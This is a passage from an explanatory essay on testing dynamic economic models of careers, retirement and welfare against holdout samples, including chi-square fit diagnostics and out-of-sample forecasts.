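Keane and Wolpin then built an extended model with 83 parameters. Skills now depreciate when a man leaves an occupation, and his first year in an occupation has a separate effect on his skill. He pays a cost to find a job in an occupation he isn't already in, and a further cost if he has never worked in it. Jobs have non-wage advantages and drawbacks, and returning to school after a break is costly. High school and college diplomas have effects beyond those of the years spent earning them. Several rewards change with age.

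The fit was much better, with the chi-square statistic at age 16 falling from 213.2 to 0.22. The estimate of β rose to about .94, so a payoff ten years away now counts for 54% as much as one today. The chi-square tests still reject the model at ages 21, 22 and 23. Keane and Wolpin concluded that a suitably extended model does "an excellent job" of fitting the choices and wages.

The jump in β matters as much as the improvement in fit. Both estimations used the same men and the same choices, but changing the form of the utility function made the men look ordinarily patient instead of extremely impatient. Rust's estimates had a similar weakness, since whether Zurcher looked patient depended on the shape of the cost function. The career data included wages and covered over a thousand decision-makers, yet the estimate of β still depended heavily on the specification.

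The near-perfect result at 16 is less impressive than it looks. In the version that Eisenhauer and colleagues describe, the extended model has separate terms for being under 18 in the reward for school and in the skills for all three occupations. The model can use these terms to adjust the shares at 16 and 17 with little effect on later ages. No such term separates ages 21 to 23 from ages 24 to 26, and the misfit remains at those ages.

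A statistic of 0.22 is suspiciously small. A true model whose parameters were known in advance would produce a value this low less than 1% of the time with four degrees of freedom, and about 10% of the time with two. The value is small mostly because the parameters could be adjusted to fit these data closely.

### A rival without the theory

Keane and Wolpin also estimated an "approximate decision rule" with 75 parameters. It relates men's choices to their schooling, experience and other characteristics, but doesn't require those choices to solve a lifetime maximisation problem. It fits the share of men making each choice between ages 16 and 26 about as well as the extended model.

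This limits what we can learn about the theory from the frequency table. Even if men did not plan ahead but followed habits that varied smoothly with age and experience, a flexible enough rule would still reproduce the table. The extended model's success shows that the theory is compatible with the choices, which the basic model's failure had left in doubt, but it gives little reason to prefer the theory to a good statistical summary.

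The models are more likely to differ at ages beyond the sample, so Keane and Wolpin compared forecasts for later ages with the Current Population Survey, the US government's large household survey. This is a harder test than checking the fit at ages 16 to 26 again. They judged the extended model's forecasts of work and wages "reasonable", an improvement on a model that predicted typical office workers would earn $400,401.

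The men in the sample were in their thirties when the paper came out, so a forecast of their behaviour at 60 could be compared only with men of an earlier generation, who had grown up with different schools and a different labour market. Whichever model was used, a mismatch might mean that the model was wrong or that the generations differed, and a good match could be luck. The comparison also involves no policy change, so it can't show whether the model would correctly predict the response to a change in tuition.

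### What the chi-squares are worth

The usual chi-square thresholds apply when the researcher fixed the predictions before seeing the data. Keane and Wolpin say in a footnote that they did not adjust their statistics for having estimated the parameters. Estimated parameters bring the predictions closer to the observed choices than the true values would, so the usual thresholds are too lenient.

The textbook remedy is to subtract one degree of freedom for each estimated parameter. That is impossible here because the extended model has 83 parameters, while eleven ages with five options each give only 44 shares that can vary freely. The model can still miss some of these shares because many of its parameters serve mainly to fit wages and the order of choices. The remedy would be wrong even with fewer parameters, because it applies to models estimated from the table itself. Yin and Ma (2013)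 point out in *Pearson-type goodness-of-fit test with bootstrap maximum likelihood estimation* that when the estimates come from maximum likelihood on the original records, the statistic generally doesn't follow a chi-square distribution.

Simulation has the opposite effect and raises the statistics. The predicted shares come from 5,000 simulated careers, so they contain sampling error too. At age 16, with 1,373 real men, this raises the expected statistic by 1,373/5,000, or 27%. By itself, that increase would make a test with four degrees of freedom reject a true model about 11% of the time instead of 5%. At age 26, with 256 men, the increase is only 5%. Simulating 100,000 careers would nearly eliminate it at both ages.

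The sample also shrinks with age, so the check is weakest at 26, the age closest to the careers that the model is supposed to forecast. If the model predicted 48% for blue-collar work and the survey showed 53%, a test of that one share would firmly reject the model with 1,373 men but would not reject it with 256.

The same men also appear year after year, so the tests at different ages aren't independent. This doesn't affect the test at any single age, which counts each man once. But if the sample happens to contain unusually many white-collar workers at 21, most will still be in white-collar jobs at 22 and 23. If the eleven tests were independent and each had a 5% error rate, a true model would fail three or more only about 1.5% of the time. Because choices persist, three failures in a row could easily be one deviation that shows up three times. For the same reason, a researcher can't add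 the eleven statistics and treat the sum as a chi-square.

Testing the 55 cells one at a time would produce two or three "significant" misses by chance even if the model were true. A cell's contribution can also understate the evidence against the model when the share is large. The 103 for school at age 16 includes the error among men in school but not the matching error among men out of school. Including both gives 285, which is the figure to compare with 3.84.

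The basic model's errors are far too large for these defects to explain. The defects matter for the extended model, because they cast doubt on whether passing the test means anything. The most serious is the respecification that Keane and colleagues warn about, since Keane and Wolpin chose many of the additions after seeing how the basic model failed. The basic model understated the effect of a first year in an occupation, so they added a separate first-year effect. It also made men switch too readily, so they added switching costs. These additions make economic sense, but Keane and Wolpin used the same data to choose them and to test the model's fit.

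### Andrews's correction

A test that allows for estimated parameters had been available for nine years. *Chi-Square Diagnostic Tests for Econometric Models* (Andrews, 1988) extended Pearson's chi-square method to models with explanatory variables and to a wide range of estimators.

The test starts from the same gaps between observed and predicted shares. Let dᵢⱼ be 1 if observation i falls in cell j and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that the estimated model gives to that event. For each cell, the researcher averages dᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ over the N observations. The averages form a list, m, and the statistic is

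N m′ V⁻¹ m

where V is the estimated variance of √N m. Pearson's statistic in effect uses the variance that the gaps would have if the parameters were known. Andrews's V also includes the effect of estimating them. If the model is correct, then in large samples the statistic follows a chi-square distribution, usually with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of cells.

V is often difficult to compute directly. Manjón-Antolín and Martínez-Ibañez (2012), in *The Chi-Square Diagnostic Test for Count Data Models*, describe a shortcut for models estimated by maximum likelihood. The researcher regresses a variable that equals 1 for every observation on the gaps dᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ, leaving out one cell, and on the scores, which are the derivatives of each observation's log-likelihood with respect to the parameters. The statistic is N times the regression's R², calculated without subtracting the mean.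 If the model is right, the gaps should average zero apart from noise, and the R² should be close to zero.

Andrews developed the theory for nondynamic models, so a researcher couldn't apply it to 12,359 yearly observations as if they were independent. But the men are independent of one another, so it should be possible to treat each man's whole history as one observation and replace the separate yearly tests with one joint test of the gaps at all eleven ages. This test would account for the persistence in each man's choices and for the estimated parameters. It would not correct for changes the researcher made after seeing an earlier misfit.

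The method seems to have spread slowly. There appears to be no count of how many applied papers on dynamic choice use it, but indirect evidence suggests limited use. The index EconPapers lists 79 citations for Andrews's 1988 companion article on applications, against 920 for the career paper. Citations are a crude measure, since a paper can cite a test without using it, or use it through software without citing it. But software was also slow to arrive. Manjón-Antolín and Martínez-Ibañez noted in 2012 that Stata, a standard statistics package in economics, did not include the test. The command in Manjon Antolin and Martinez (2014), *The chi-squared goodness-of-fit test for count-data models*, can be run after fitting any of four models of counts, such as the number of visits to a doctor, but not after fitting a dynamic choice model.

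Yin and Ma propose another method that uses estimates from bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the original data. Methods that require many re-estimations are hard to apply to career models because of the computing time. Eisenhauer and colleagues ruled out a standard bootstrap for this reason, since each estimation requires solving the model thousands of times and a single solution can take minutes.

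Later papers still describe fit in general terms. *Career and Family Decisions* (Eckstein, Keane and Lifshitz, 2019) models work, education, marriage and fertility across generations, and its abstract reports "an excellent fit". The curves may well be that close, but we can't tell from this description how many other models would fit as closely.

### Estimating the model again

Eisenhauer and colleagues obtained the original data from Keane and Wolpin and re-estimated the extended model, this time with 88 parameters. They reproduced the core results. Men discount the future by about 6% a year, and an extra year of school raises white-collar wages by about 6% and blue-collar wages by about 2%. The simulated choices and wages again follow the survey closely.

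The replicators could not work out exactly how the original model treated the military. A footnote in the 1997 paper states that the non-wage reward for military service depends on age, but they could not determine how. An equation in the appendix has no shock to military wages, although a table reports estimates for one. The military never accounts for more than about 8% of the men, so this may not matter much for the main results, but the published description was not complete enough for an exact replication.

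The published estimates are harder to reproduce. Eisenhauer's group also develops respy, an open-source program for solving and estimating models of this kind. A tutorial in its documentation, respy's *Keane and Wolpin (1997)*, runs the program with the printed parameters of both models, and the resulting careers differ from those in the paper. For the basic model, far too many men choose white-collar work and too few choose anything else. The tutorial doesn't identify the cause, which could be a difference between respy and the original program, a misprint, or a detail the paper left out.

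The tutorial also shows how little the sample restricts later wages. It changes the squared-experience coefficient in the basic model's white-collar wage equation by hand, from −0.0461 to −0.15 (with squared experience divided by 100), and obtains a much more realistic curve. The change lowers the predicted wage by less than 2% for a man with four years of experience, 10% for a man with ten years, and about 80% for a man with forty.

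They then re-estimated both models by looking for parameters that reproduce a chosen list of statistics, including the share of men in each option in each year. As expected, the new estimates match those shares much better than the published ones do, but a frequency table can't test a model that was fitted to it.

The respy team found several other sets of parameters for the extended model that fit the eleven observed years about equally well but imply very different careers afterwards. They advise caution even with their preferred estimates. These alternatives are more worrying than a failed chi-square test at age 22, because the men in the model choose school and jobs partly with their later careers in mind. Estimates that imply different later careers may also imply different reasons for a man of 18 to go to college.

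That matters for the policy that Keane and Wolpin wanted to study, a college tuition subsidy of $2,000. At their best estimates, Eisenhauer and colleagues predict that the subsidy would raise average schooling by 0.65 years and the share of men who graduate from college by 13 percentage points. To measure the uncertainty in the schooling estimate, they drew 30,000 sets of parameters from the estimated sampling distribution, kept those inside a 90% confidence region, and computed the effect of the subsidy for each. The effects range from 0.15 to 1.10 years. Taking the extremes over a region with 88 dimensions tends to give a wide range, but even the middle of this one leaves a government unsure how much schooling the subsidy would add.

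The range is wider for some of the hidden types. For men of the third type, who average about 12 years of schooling, the predicted gain runs from 0 to 1.2 years. A government that trusted the best estimates would aim the subsidy at the second type, with a predicted gain of 0.81 years. A government that wanted the largest gain in the worst case would choose the first type, most of whom already finish college, because their gain is at least 0.18 years under every set of parameters considered. In practice, it would also have to find out which type each young man belonged to. All of these ranges take the form of the model as given, so they include the uncertainty from a limited sample of men but not the chance that a different set of switching costs, age effects or types would have fitted the same eleven years just as well.

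## Retirement: three models tested on a temporary pension offer

Keane and Wolpin could not check their forecast of a college subsidy, because the men in their sample never received one. Economists who studied retirement could check their forecasts, because in 1982 a Fortune 500 company unexpectedly offered its older office workers a bonus for retiring that year. In *Three Models of Retirement* (1992), Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise estimated three kinds of model on the workers' decisions in 1980, then used each to predict how many workers of each age would leave in 1982.

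The sample was 993 men in nonmanagerial jobs who were at least 50 at the start of 1980. Of these, 800 were still at the company in 1982. The company's records show when a man left but not whether he took another job, so "retirement" here means leaving the company.

### The pension plan and the bonus

The ordinary pension plan already gave these men strong reasons to leave at some ages and stay at others. A man who left before 55 could draw his pension early, but the company cut it by about 7% for each year before 65, which roughly cancelled the gain from drawing it for longer. If he stayed until 55, the cut was only about 3% a year. The company also waited until he was 65 to make a deduction for Social Security, the US state pension. For a typical man, turning 55 while still at the company raised the value of his retirement benefits from about $33,000 to $56,000, an increase of more than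 a year's pay. By 62 or 63, he lost so much in benefits by staying that another year's work earned him almost nothing overall.

The 1982 offer gave men who left that year a bonus of three to twelve months' salary. It covered workers aged 55 to 65 with pension rights, and everyone over 65. The bonus was typically largest between ages 58 and 62 and smallest at 55 and 65.

### Three ways to decide

The option-value model comes from Stock and Wise (1990), in *Pensions, the Option Value of Work, and Retirement*, who built it to study salesmen at the same company. Each year, a worker of age t compares retiring now with retiring at every later age up to 70, when he has to leave. Leaving out the shocks and the chance of dying early, the value of retiring at age r is

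V(r) = Σ β^(s−t) Yₛ^γ (working years, s = t to r − 1) + Σ β^(s−t) [kBₛ(r)]^γ (retired years, s = r onwards)

Here Yₛ is his pay at age s, and Bₛ(r) is his income from the pension and Social Security at that age if he retires at r. The parameter γ governs how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, and k is the value of a dollar of retirement income relative to a dollar he has to work for. He keeps working if retiring at the best later date has a higher expected value than retiring now.

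A worker in a full dynamic programming model has the same kind of preferences but values waiting differently. Let R be the value of being retired next year and K the value of working next year, neither of which he knows yet. The two rules value next year's choice as

Option value: max{E[R], E[K]}

Dynamic programming: E[max{R, K}]

The second is never smaller than the first, because a worker who waits can choose after he learns R and K. Rust gave a two-year example in a comment on Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise's follow-up study, *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (1994). Suppose a year of work is worth 1, a year of retirement is worth 1.2, and there is no discounting. Retiring now is worth 2.4 and working one more year is worth 2.2, so the worker retires under both rules.

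Now suppose next year's wage is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8. Its average is still 1, so the option-value worker still retires. The dynamic programming worker knows he would retire if the wage turned out low and keep working if it turned out high. Next year is therefore worth (1.2 + 1.8)/2 = 1.5 to him, which brings the total value of working now to 2.5, so he stays. Rust called the name "option value" a misnomer, since the model ignores the value of keeping this option open. The two rules agree if the future is certain.

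Stock and Wise took the shortcut to save computation. Calculating the expected maximum requires an integral that gains a dimension with each future year, up to about twenty in their data. Economists usually keep this manageable by assuming that shocks are independent from year to year. The option-value model doesn't need that assumption, and Lumsdaine and colleagues let its shocks persist, so a man whose health makes work hard this year expects the same next year. Their comparison therefore changes both the decision rule and the treatment of shocks. They estimated two dynamic programming models, one with extreme-value shocks and one with normal shocks.

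The third model is a probit, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It turns a weighted sum of a worker's characteristics into a probability of leaving. Of the ten versions tried, one used next year's pay, the present values of the worker's pension and Social Security, and how much those two values would change if he worked another year. Another used his age and an option value calculated with assumed preferences (β = .95, k = 1, γ = 1).

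### The best fit in 1980 gave a poor forecast for 1982

The chi-squares in the table compare actual and predicted departures by age.

| Model | β | Log-likelihood, 1980 | Chi-square, 1980 | Chi-square, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit: pay, pension and Social Security | – | −281.4 | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Probit: calculated option value and age | .95 (assumed) | −277.8 | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Option value | .895 | −280.3 | 53.5 | 37.5 |
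| Dynamic programming, extreme-value shocks | .620 | −279.6 | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | .916 | −276.5 | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The first probit has the lowest 1980 chi-square, but it greatly overpredicted departures under the bonus. The probit with age has a higher likelihood than the option-value model, yet it predicted almost no response. Age, which a bonus doesn't change, accounts for much of the 1980 pattern. A researcher who chose among the models on within-sample fit could easily have picked one of these two probits.

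The next table gives the percentage of workers who left at each age. The dynamic programming column is the version with extreme-value shocks.

| Age | Actual 1981 | Actual 1982 | Option value, 1982 | Dynamic programming, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 56 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 57 | 6.6 | 10.5 | 23.2 | 26.4 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
| 59 | 1.4 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
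| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 61 | 15.9 | 50.8 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 63 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| 65 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 45.4 | 54.3 |

A forecast that the 1981 rates would continue would have been off by an average of 23 percentage points across these ages. The option-value model was off by 14 points and the dynamic programming model by 13. Both got the large rise among men around 60 roughly right, which is impressive for models estimated on a year without a bonus. Both also predicted that many men of 56 and 57 would take the offer, but few did.

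Lumsdaine and colleagues thought the option-value model forecast slightly better, but dynamic programming does better on their own chi-square statistics. The two assessments depend mostly on different ages. The option-value model's predictions are closer to the actual departure rates from 57 to 62, and closer to the cumulative share of men who had left. From 63 to 65, however, it predicts departure rates of about 45% when the actual rates were 65% to 90%, and large errors add disproportionately to the chi-square.

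### What the bonus could not settle

Lumsdaine and her co-authors attribute the probits' failure to their looking only one year ahead, while the other models consider every possible retirement date. This can't fully explain the failure, because the probit with a calculated option value also takes every future date into account, and it forecast poorly too. That probit may have failed because it assumes people value a dollar of pension no more than a dollar of pay.

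The estimates of β also make it hard to attribute the good forecasts to foresight. With β at .62, a payoff five years away counts for 9% as much as one today, and with β at .916 it counts for 64%. Both values come from dynamic programming models of the same men that differ mainly in the assumed distribution of the shocks. Rust found it "a bit disturbing" that such different parameters gave such similar predictions. Stock and Wise had already found a milder form of the problem with the salesmen, for whom they estimated β at .78, but fixing it at .90 lowered the log-likelihood by only 0.8.

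These differences matter for other policies. Lumsdaine's team also simulated a rule that made workers wait until 65 for Social Security, instead of 62. The option-value model predicts that the departure rate at age 62 would fall from 26% to 22%. The dynamic programming model predicts a fall from 24% to about 21% with normal shocks, and from 27% to 18% with extreme-value shocks. The test on the bonus gave little indication that the two dynamic programming models would disagree this much.

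Getting the workers' incentives wrong caused larger errors than the choice among these models. When the researchers re-estimated the normal-shock model without the company pension, which earlier studies of Social Security had to leave out for lack of data, the predicted fall was from 29% to 8%.

James Smith, in another comment on the 1994 study, warned that companies tend to offer such bonuses when they are in trouble, so workers may leave because they fear for their jobs or expect smaller raises. If that happened in 1982, the bonus itself had a smaller effect than the table suggests, and the models' overpredictions for workers in their late fifties are worse than they look. Sylvester Schieber, a benefits consultant who commented on the 1992 paper, noted that it tested how many workers would leave but not which ones. Employers care about both because they don't want to lose their best workers.

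### Other employers

The 1994 study repeated the test at a second company, which offered a similar bonus in the first two months of 1983. Departure rates rose to three to five times their 1982 levels. For men and women together, the option-value model fitted the 1982 data better, with a lower chi-square than dynamic programming (30.9 against 59.2). Dynamic programming forecast the response to the bonus better, with a chi-square of 68.7 against 86.5 for option value. The estimates of β were even further apart than before, at .963 for option value and .564 for dynamic programming.

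An estimate for 400 men at this company gives a stronger reason to doubt that the forecasts depend on foresight. The estimate of β in the dynamic programming model was .185 (standard error .337), which means a payoff two years away counts for about 3% as much as one today. Lumsdaine and colleagues did not believe the figure, but they kept it to speed up a second estimation, which corrected the pension rules for employees hired before 1951. The corrected model, still nearly myopic, predicted departures under the bonus very accurately at most ages. The correction cut its chi-square for the bonus period from 79.0 to 37.8.

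The option-value model had a clearer advantage among Air Force pilots. Ausink and Wise (1996), in *The Military Pension, Compensation, and Retirement of U.S. Air Force Pilots*, studied 1,803 pilots who would receive no pension unless they served for twenty years. The option-value model fit better, with a chi-square of 29.3 against 52.1 for dynamic programming. It also forecast better for pilots in a different command, and for the following year, when the Air Force introduced a bonus for staying. Most of its advantage came after twenty years of service, when departure rates swing widely. But here too the option-value model had persistent shocks and the dynamic programming model had independent ones, so its better fit may be evidence for persistent shocks and little evidence about the decision rule.

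All these estimates also ignore the earlier retirement decisions of people still employed at the start of the data. Someone still working at 62 has already turned down several chances to retire, and probably likes the job more than most. Stock and Wise knew about this problem but found it impractical to correct. Belloni and Alessie (2010), in *Retirement choices in Italy*, applied the correction to Italian data, apparently for the first time. For women, it gave plausible estimates of the value of leisure, which they say researchers typically underestimate.

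### Do workers solve the dynamic programme?

Two different decision rules forecast retirements under the bonus about equally well, so a good forecast can't show that workers follow either one. Lumsdaine and colleagues argued that solving a full dynamic programme may be beyond most people, and that economists should look for the rule that best approximates what people do, even if it isn't optimal. Rust agreed that data should settle this, but he doubted that workers would choose the option-value rule for its simplicity. A desktop computer of the time could solve either model quickly, and he thought people reason far better than such a machine.

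Rust attributed the similar forecasts to the small amount of uncertainty in the models. Both assume that workers know their future wages, and the estimated shocks are small, so the expected maximum is close to the maximum of the expected values. He thought the forecasts would diverge if the models allowed for uncertain wages or medical bills.

Medical bills might also explain why both models predict far too few departures at 65, when Americans qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The 1994 study added Medicare at its average cost, but this did not help. Rust objected that people value insurance because it protects them from rare, ruinous bills, a risk that average cost does not reflect. He reported that his work with Christopher Phelan reproduced the peak at 65 by modelling the whole distribution of medical costs.

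In *Approximate Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, Stern (1997) found that the maximum of expected values is often a poor substitute for the expected maximum. This is a serious problem for researchers who use the option-value model to save time but believe that workers solve the full problem, and it matters less for those who think workers use the shortcut themselves. Stern also found that solving the full problem with the wrong distribution of shocks causes only small errors. This is consistent with the similar forecasts from the two dynamic programming models, but the distribution still matters to anyone who wants to know β, because the estimate moved from .62 to .92 when the distribution changed.

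Schieber suggested that workers do something simpler than either rule: they see which retired colleagues live as well as they themselves hope to, and retire when their own circumstances match those colleagues'. None of these studies tested that idea, though it too might predict that a bonus would lead workers to retire earlier.

Robert Willis, commenting on the Air Force study, asked how literally to take the estimated preferences. The estimates imply that pilots value a dollar of pension as much as $3.28 of pay in the option-value model and $1.44 in the dynamic programming model. His more cautious reading was that such parameters may only give a model enough flexibility to fit the data.

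## Welfare benefits: holding out a state with different rules

Lumsdaine and colleagues could test their retirement forecasts only because a company happened to offer a bonus. Such events are rare, and economists can't schedule them. In *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, Keane and Wolpin (2005) proposed a substitute that needs only ordinary survey data. The researcher finds people in the sample who already live under very different rules and keeps them out of the estimation.

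A random holdout sample would be a weaker test, because the women in it would face the same benefit rules as the women in the estimation sample. When the rules differ a lot, a wrong model is less likely to predict accurately by luck. In the published version, Keane and Wolpin (2007) recommend holding out a sample that differs "along the policy dimension that the model is meant to forecast".

Michael Keane and Robert Moffitt had earlier run a similar test that held out a period. They estimated a model of work and welfare on data from after a 1981 federal law changed the welfare rules, then used it to predict behaviour before the law. Things other than policy may also change between two periods. Holding out a state avoids that problem, though states also differ in more than their policies.

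### Women in six states

Keane and Wolpin later studied women from the survey behind their career model. Each state set its own benefit levels under Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a programme that paid cash mainly to single mothers. Between 1967 and 1990, a mother with one child and no earnings could receive an average of $654 a month in Michigan, $589 in California, $574 in New York, $489 in Ohio and $480 in North Carolina (in 1987 dollars, including food stamps). Keane and Wolpin estimated the model on these five states and held out Texas, where the average was only $377.

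Every six months from age 14, a woman in the model decides whether to attend school, work part-time or full-time, marry, become pregnant and claim welfare. She has up to 36 combinations to choose from. Job offers and marriage offers arrive at random. Work experience raises her later wages, and schooling raises her wages and the likely earnings of a future husband. If she marries, she can't claim welfare. The model includes six unobserved types of women. The discount factor β is .93 and has no standard error in the table of estimates, so Keane and Wolpin evidently fixed it in advance.

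Benefits changed from year to year, and a woman deciding whether to have a child cares about future benefits as well as this year's. Keane and Wolpin therefore summarised each state's rules in each year with five numbers, and assumed that women forecast them from the past pattern in their own state. A cut that women expect to last can then affect behaviour more than a temporary one.

The table gives percentages for women aged 22 to 25. The last column is the model's counterfactual prediction for the five estimation states under the Texas benefit rules.

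| Outcome | Five states, actual | Five states, model | Texas, actual | Texas, model | Five states with Texas benefits, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On welfare, white | 6.4 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| On welfare, black | 26.9 | 24.9 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 20.4 |
| On welfare, Hispanic | 15.0 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Working, white | 72.4 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Working, black | 56.8 | 59.5 | 73.1 | 70.7 | 62.9 |
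| Working, Hispanic | 58.7 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The model predicted welfare receipt in Texas almost exactly for Hispanic women in this age group and within a percentage point for white women. It did worse for black women, especially at ages 26 to 29, when it predicted 17.7% and the actual figure was 7.3%. It was still closer than a forecast that black women in Texas would behave like those in the other five states, which would have been off by 14 points at those ages.

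The model also predicted schooling closely. White women in Texas had completed 13.27 years by age 24, against a prediction of 13.24, and the errors for black and Hispanic women were below 0.3 years. The totals for work don't show that the model predicted too much part-time work. Among white women aged 26 to 29 in Texas, it predicted that 16.5% would work part-time, but only 6.6% did.

### Four simpler models

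Keane and Wolpin compared the dynamic model with four logit models, which relate women's choices to their age, schooling, children, recent choices and benefits without solving a lifetime problem. Two logits use a single benefit figure, the amount paid to a mother with one child and no earnings. The other two use all five numbers that describe the benefit rules. Within each pair, one logit includes state effects (a separate adjustment for each state), and the other replaces them with the state's average benefits from 1967 to 1990.

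The next table gives the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual percentages across ages. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over white, black and Hispanic women.

| Model | Welfare, five states | Welfare, Texas | Work, five states | Work, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit: one benefit figure, state effects | 2.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
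| Logit: one benefit figure, state average | 3.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Logit: five benefit figures, state effects | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Logit: five benefit figures, state averages | 2.9 | 83.4 | 4.8 | 21.3 |
| Dynamic model | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

The five models fit about equally well within the sample, but the logit with five state averages fails in Texas. Its errors imply that it predicted roughly four in five women would be on welfare, when the actual share among white women was 0.4%. The extra benefit figures had improved the fit within the sample enough that an ordinary significance test would have favoured including them.

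Keane and Wolpin attribute the failure to overfitting, which the small number of states may explain. Five averages can reproduce any pattern of differences among five states, so the data barely constrain what those averages imply for a sixth. A random holdout sample from the same five states would probably not have revealed the overfitting.

The two logits with state effects have the smallest errors in Texas, but the comparison is unfair to the other models. Estimating a logit without Texas data gives no Texas effect, so Keane and Wolpin estimated that effect from the Texas data while keeping the other coefficients fixed. The predictions of these two logits therefore use information about how Texan women behaved on average.

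The logit with one state average is a fairer comparison for the dynamic model because it needed no Texas effect. Across four outcomes (welfare, work, school and pregnancy) and three groups of women, the dynamic model has the smaller error in five of the twelve comparisons and the logit in seven. On this evidence, assuming that women plan ahead did not make the forecasts for Texas more accurate.

### Giving the other states Texas's benefits

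Keane and Wolpin noted that the holdout results favoured the logit with one benefit figure and state effects. They then used it to predict what would happen if the five estimation states adopted the Texas rules. Among black women aged 22 to 25, it predicted that cutting benefits would raise the share on welfare from 24% to 58% and lower the share at work from 56% to 23%. It also predicted that black women would average 3.9 children before age 28, instead of 1.3.

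The model that did best in the holdout test was therefore one in which lower benefits attract people to welfare. The Texas effect helps explain why the test did not reveal this problem. Keane and Wolpin estimated the effect from Texan women's choices, so it could offset the error in the benefit coefficient.

The wrong sign probably comes from the state effects. They absorb the lasting differences between generous and less generous states, so the logit estimates the effect of benefits only from changes over time within each state. Keane and Wolpin suggest that recessions may have put more women on welfare and also led states to cut benefits. The logit would then show lower benefits going with more claims.

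The logit with one state average gets the direction right, but its predictions are still hard to believe. It predicts that the share of black women aged 22 to 25 on welfare would fall by 15 points while the share at work rose by 20. Average schooling would also fall, although a woman who expects to work more has more reason to study. The dynamic model predicts that the share on welfare would fall by 4.5 points, the share at work would rise by 3.4 points, and schooling would increase very slightly.

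Keane and Wolpin judged these forecasts by whether welfare receipt fell, work rose by no more than welfare fell, and schooling did not decline. They rejected all four logits and kept the dynamic model. But nobody observed the five states under Texas's rules, and these criteria come from much the same economic theory as the model. Keane and Wolpin even count it as a strength that the model's economic assumptions guarantee this kind of result. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that the model's predictions are accurate, although failing it is still a good reason to distrust the logits.

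The dynamic model doesn't meet the expectations perfectly either. Keane and Wolpin write that welfare falls by more than work rises in every age group, but in their table, welfare falls by 3.6 points and work rises by 4.0 for black women aged 26 to 29. This discrepancy is tiny compared with the logits' errors.

### How much of the test was about benefits?

The counterfactual can also help interpret the holdout test. For black women aged 22 to 25, the model predicts a welfare rate 11.9 percentage points lower in Texas than in the other five states. Giving those states the Texas rules lowers their predicted rate by only 4.5 points. Across the three groups of women and ages 18 to 29, the benefit rules account for a quarter to a half of the predicted gap.

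The rest must come from other differences between Texas and the five states. The women's parents had different amounts of schooling, and the model allows tastes, wages and husbands' earnings to vary by state. Keane and Wolpin do not explain in the 2005 paper how they chose the values for Texas. If they used Texan women's choices to set them, the dynamic model had some of the same advantage as the logits with state effects.

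The model missed a difference in marriage rates. Among black women aged 26 to 29, 41% were married in Texas, compared with 25% in the other states, but the model predicted only 26% for Texas. Married women in the model can't claim welfare, so predicting too few marriages would leave too many women eligible, which may partly explain why the model overpredicted welfare use in this group. Lower benefits might have encouraged marriage in Texas more than the model allows, or marriage there might have been more common for unrelated reasons. We can't distinguish these explanations with a single held-out state, because the many Texas women in the sample all lived under one state's policy.

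A researcher could learn more by holding out each of the six states in turn, though this would require estimating the model again each time. If the errors were larger for states whose benefits were further from those in the estimation sample, the model would probably have the wrong response to benefits. If the errors were unrelated to benefits, other differences between states would be a more likely cause.

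Benefits in Texas were also only moderately below the range in the estimation data. In 1990, a mother with one child and no earnings could receive between $438 and $594 a month in the five estimation states, and $343 in Texas. Texas is a useful test of a large benefit cut, but the programme worked in the same basic way everywhere. The reforms of the 1990s added work requirements and time limits. A model could predict behaviour in Texas well and still be wrong about how women respond when their benefits are due to run out. Keane and Wolpin planned to test their model against those reforms.

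Keane and Wolpin concluded that the model predicted behaviour in Texas "acceptably well", by what they called their own subjective standards. They set no pass mark in advance, so readers have to decide which errors matter. The results give some reason to use the model to predict average schooling, but a government using it to budget for welfare claims by black women should expect large errors.

Holding out Texas also removed some of the best evidence about how women respond to benefits, because Texas had the lowest benefits. Galiani and Pantano recommend that, where possible, researchers use some of the credible variation in policy for estimation and reserve some for validation.

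### Carmakers after the 2008 petrol price rise

Xu, Silva-Risso and Wilbur (2017), in *Dynamic Quality Ladder Model Predictions in Nonrandom Holdout Samples*, applied the same idea to companies. They observed that researchers studying competition between forward-looking firms rarely used holdout tests. They checked 125 published papers that cite a standard method for solving such models and found none that had validated its model on a holdout sample.

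In a dynamic quality ladder model, each firm chooses how much to invest in improving its product to maximise its expected discounted profits, taking its rivals' plans into account. Xu and colleagues modelled the four largest makers of compact cars, midsize cars and full-size pickups. Each maker's perceived quality has one of seven to nine levels, depending on the category. A firm that invests x moves up a level that year with probability ρx/(1 + ρx), where ρ measures how effective investment is. An industry-wide shock moves every firm down a level with probability δ.

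Xu and colleagues could not observe quality or investment. They inferred quality from sales, reasoning that a car that sells well at its price must appeal to buyers, and assumed that firms invested according to the model. They estimated the model on data up to 2007. In 2008, petrol rose above $4 a gallon, and sales fell by 20% for pickups, 11% for midsize cars and 1% for compact cars. Xu and colleagues solved the model again with the higher fuel costs and forecast 2008 to 2011.

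The benchmark was a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each firm's quality from all four firms' quality in the previous year. The table divides the quality ladder model's average error in predicting quality by the autoregression's, so a number below 1 means the quality ladder model had the smaller average error.

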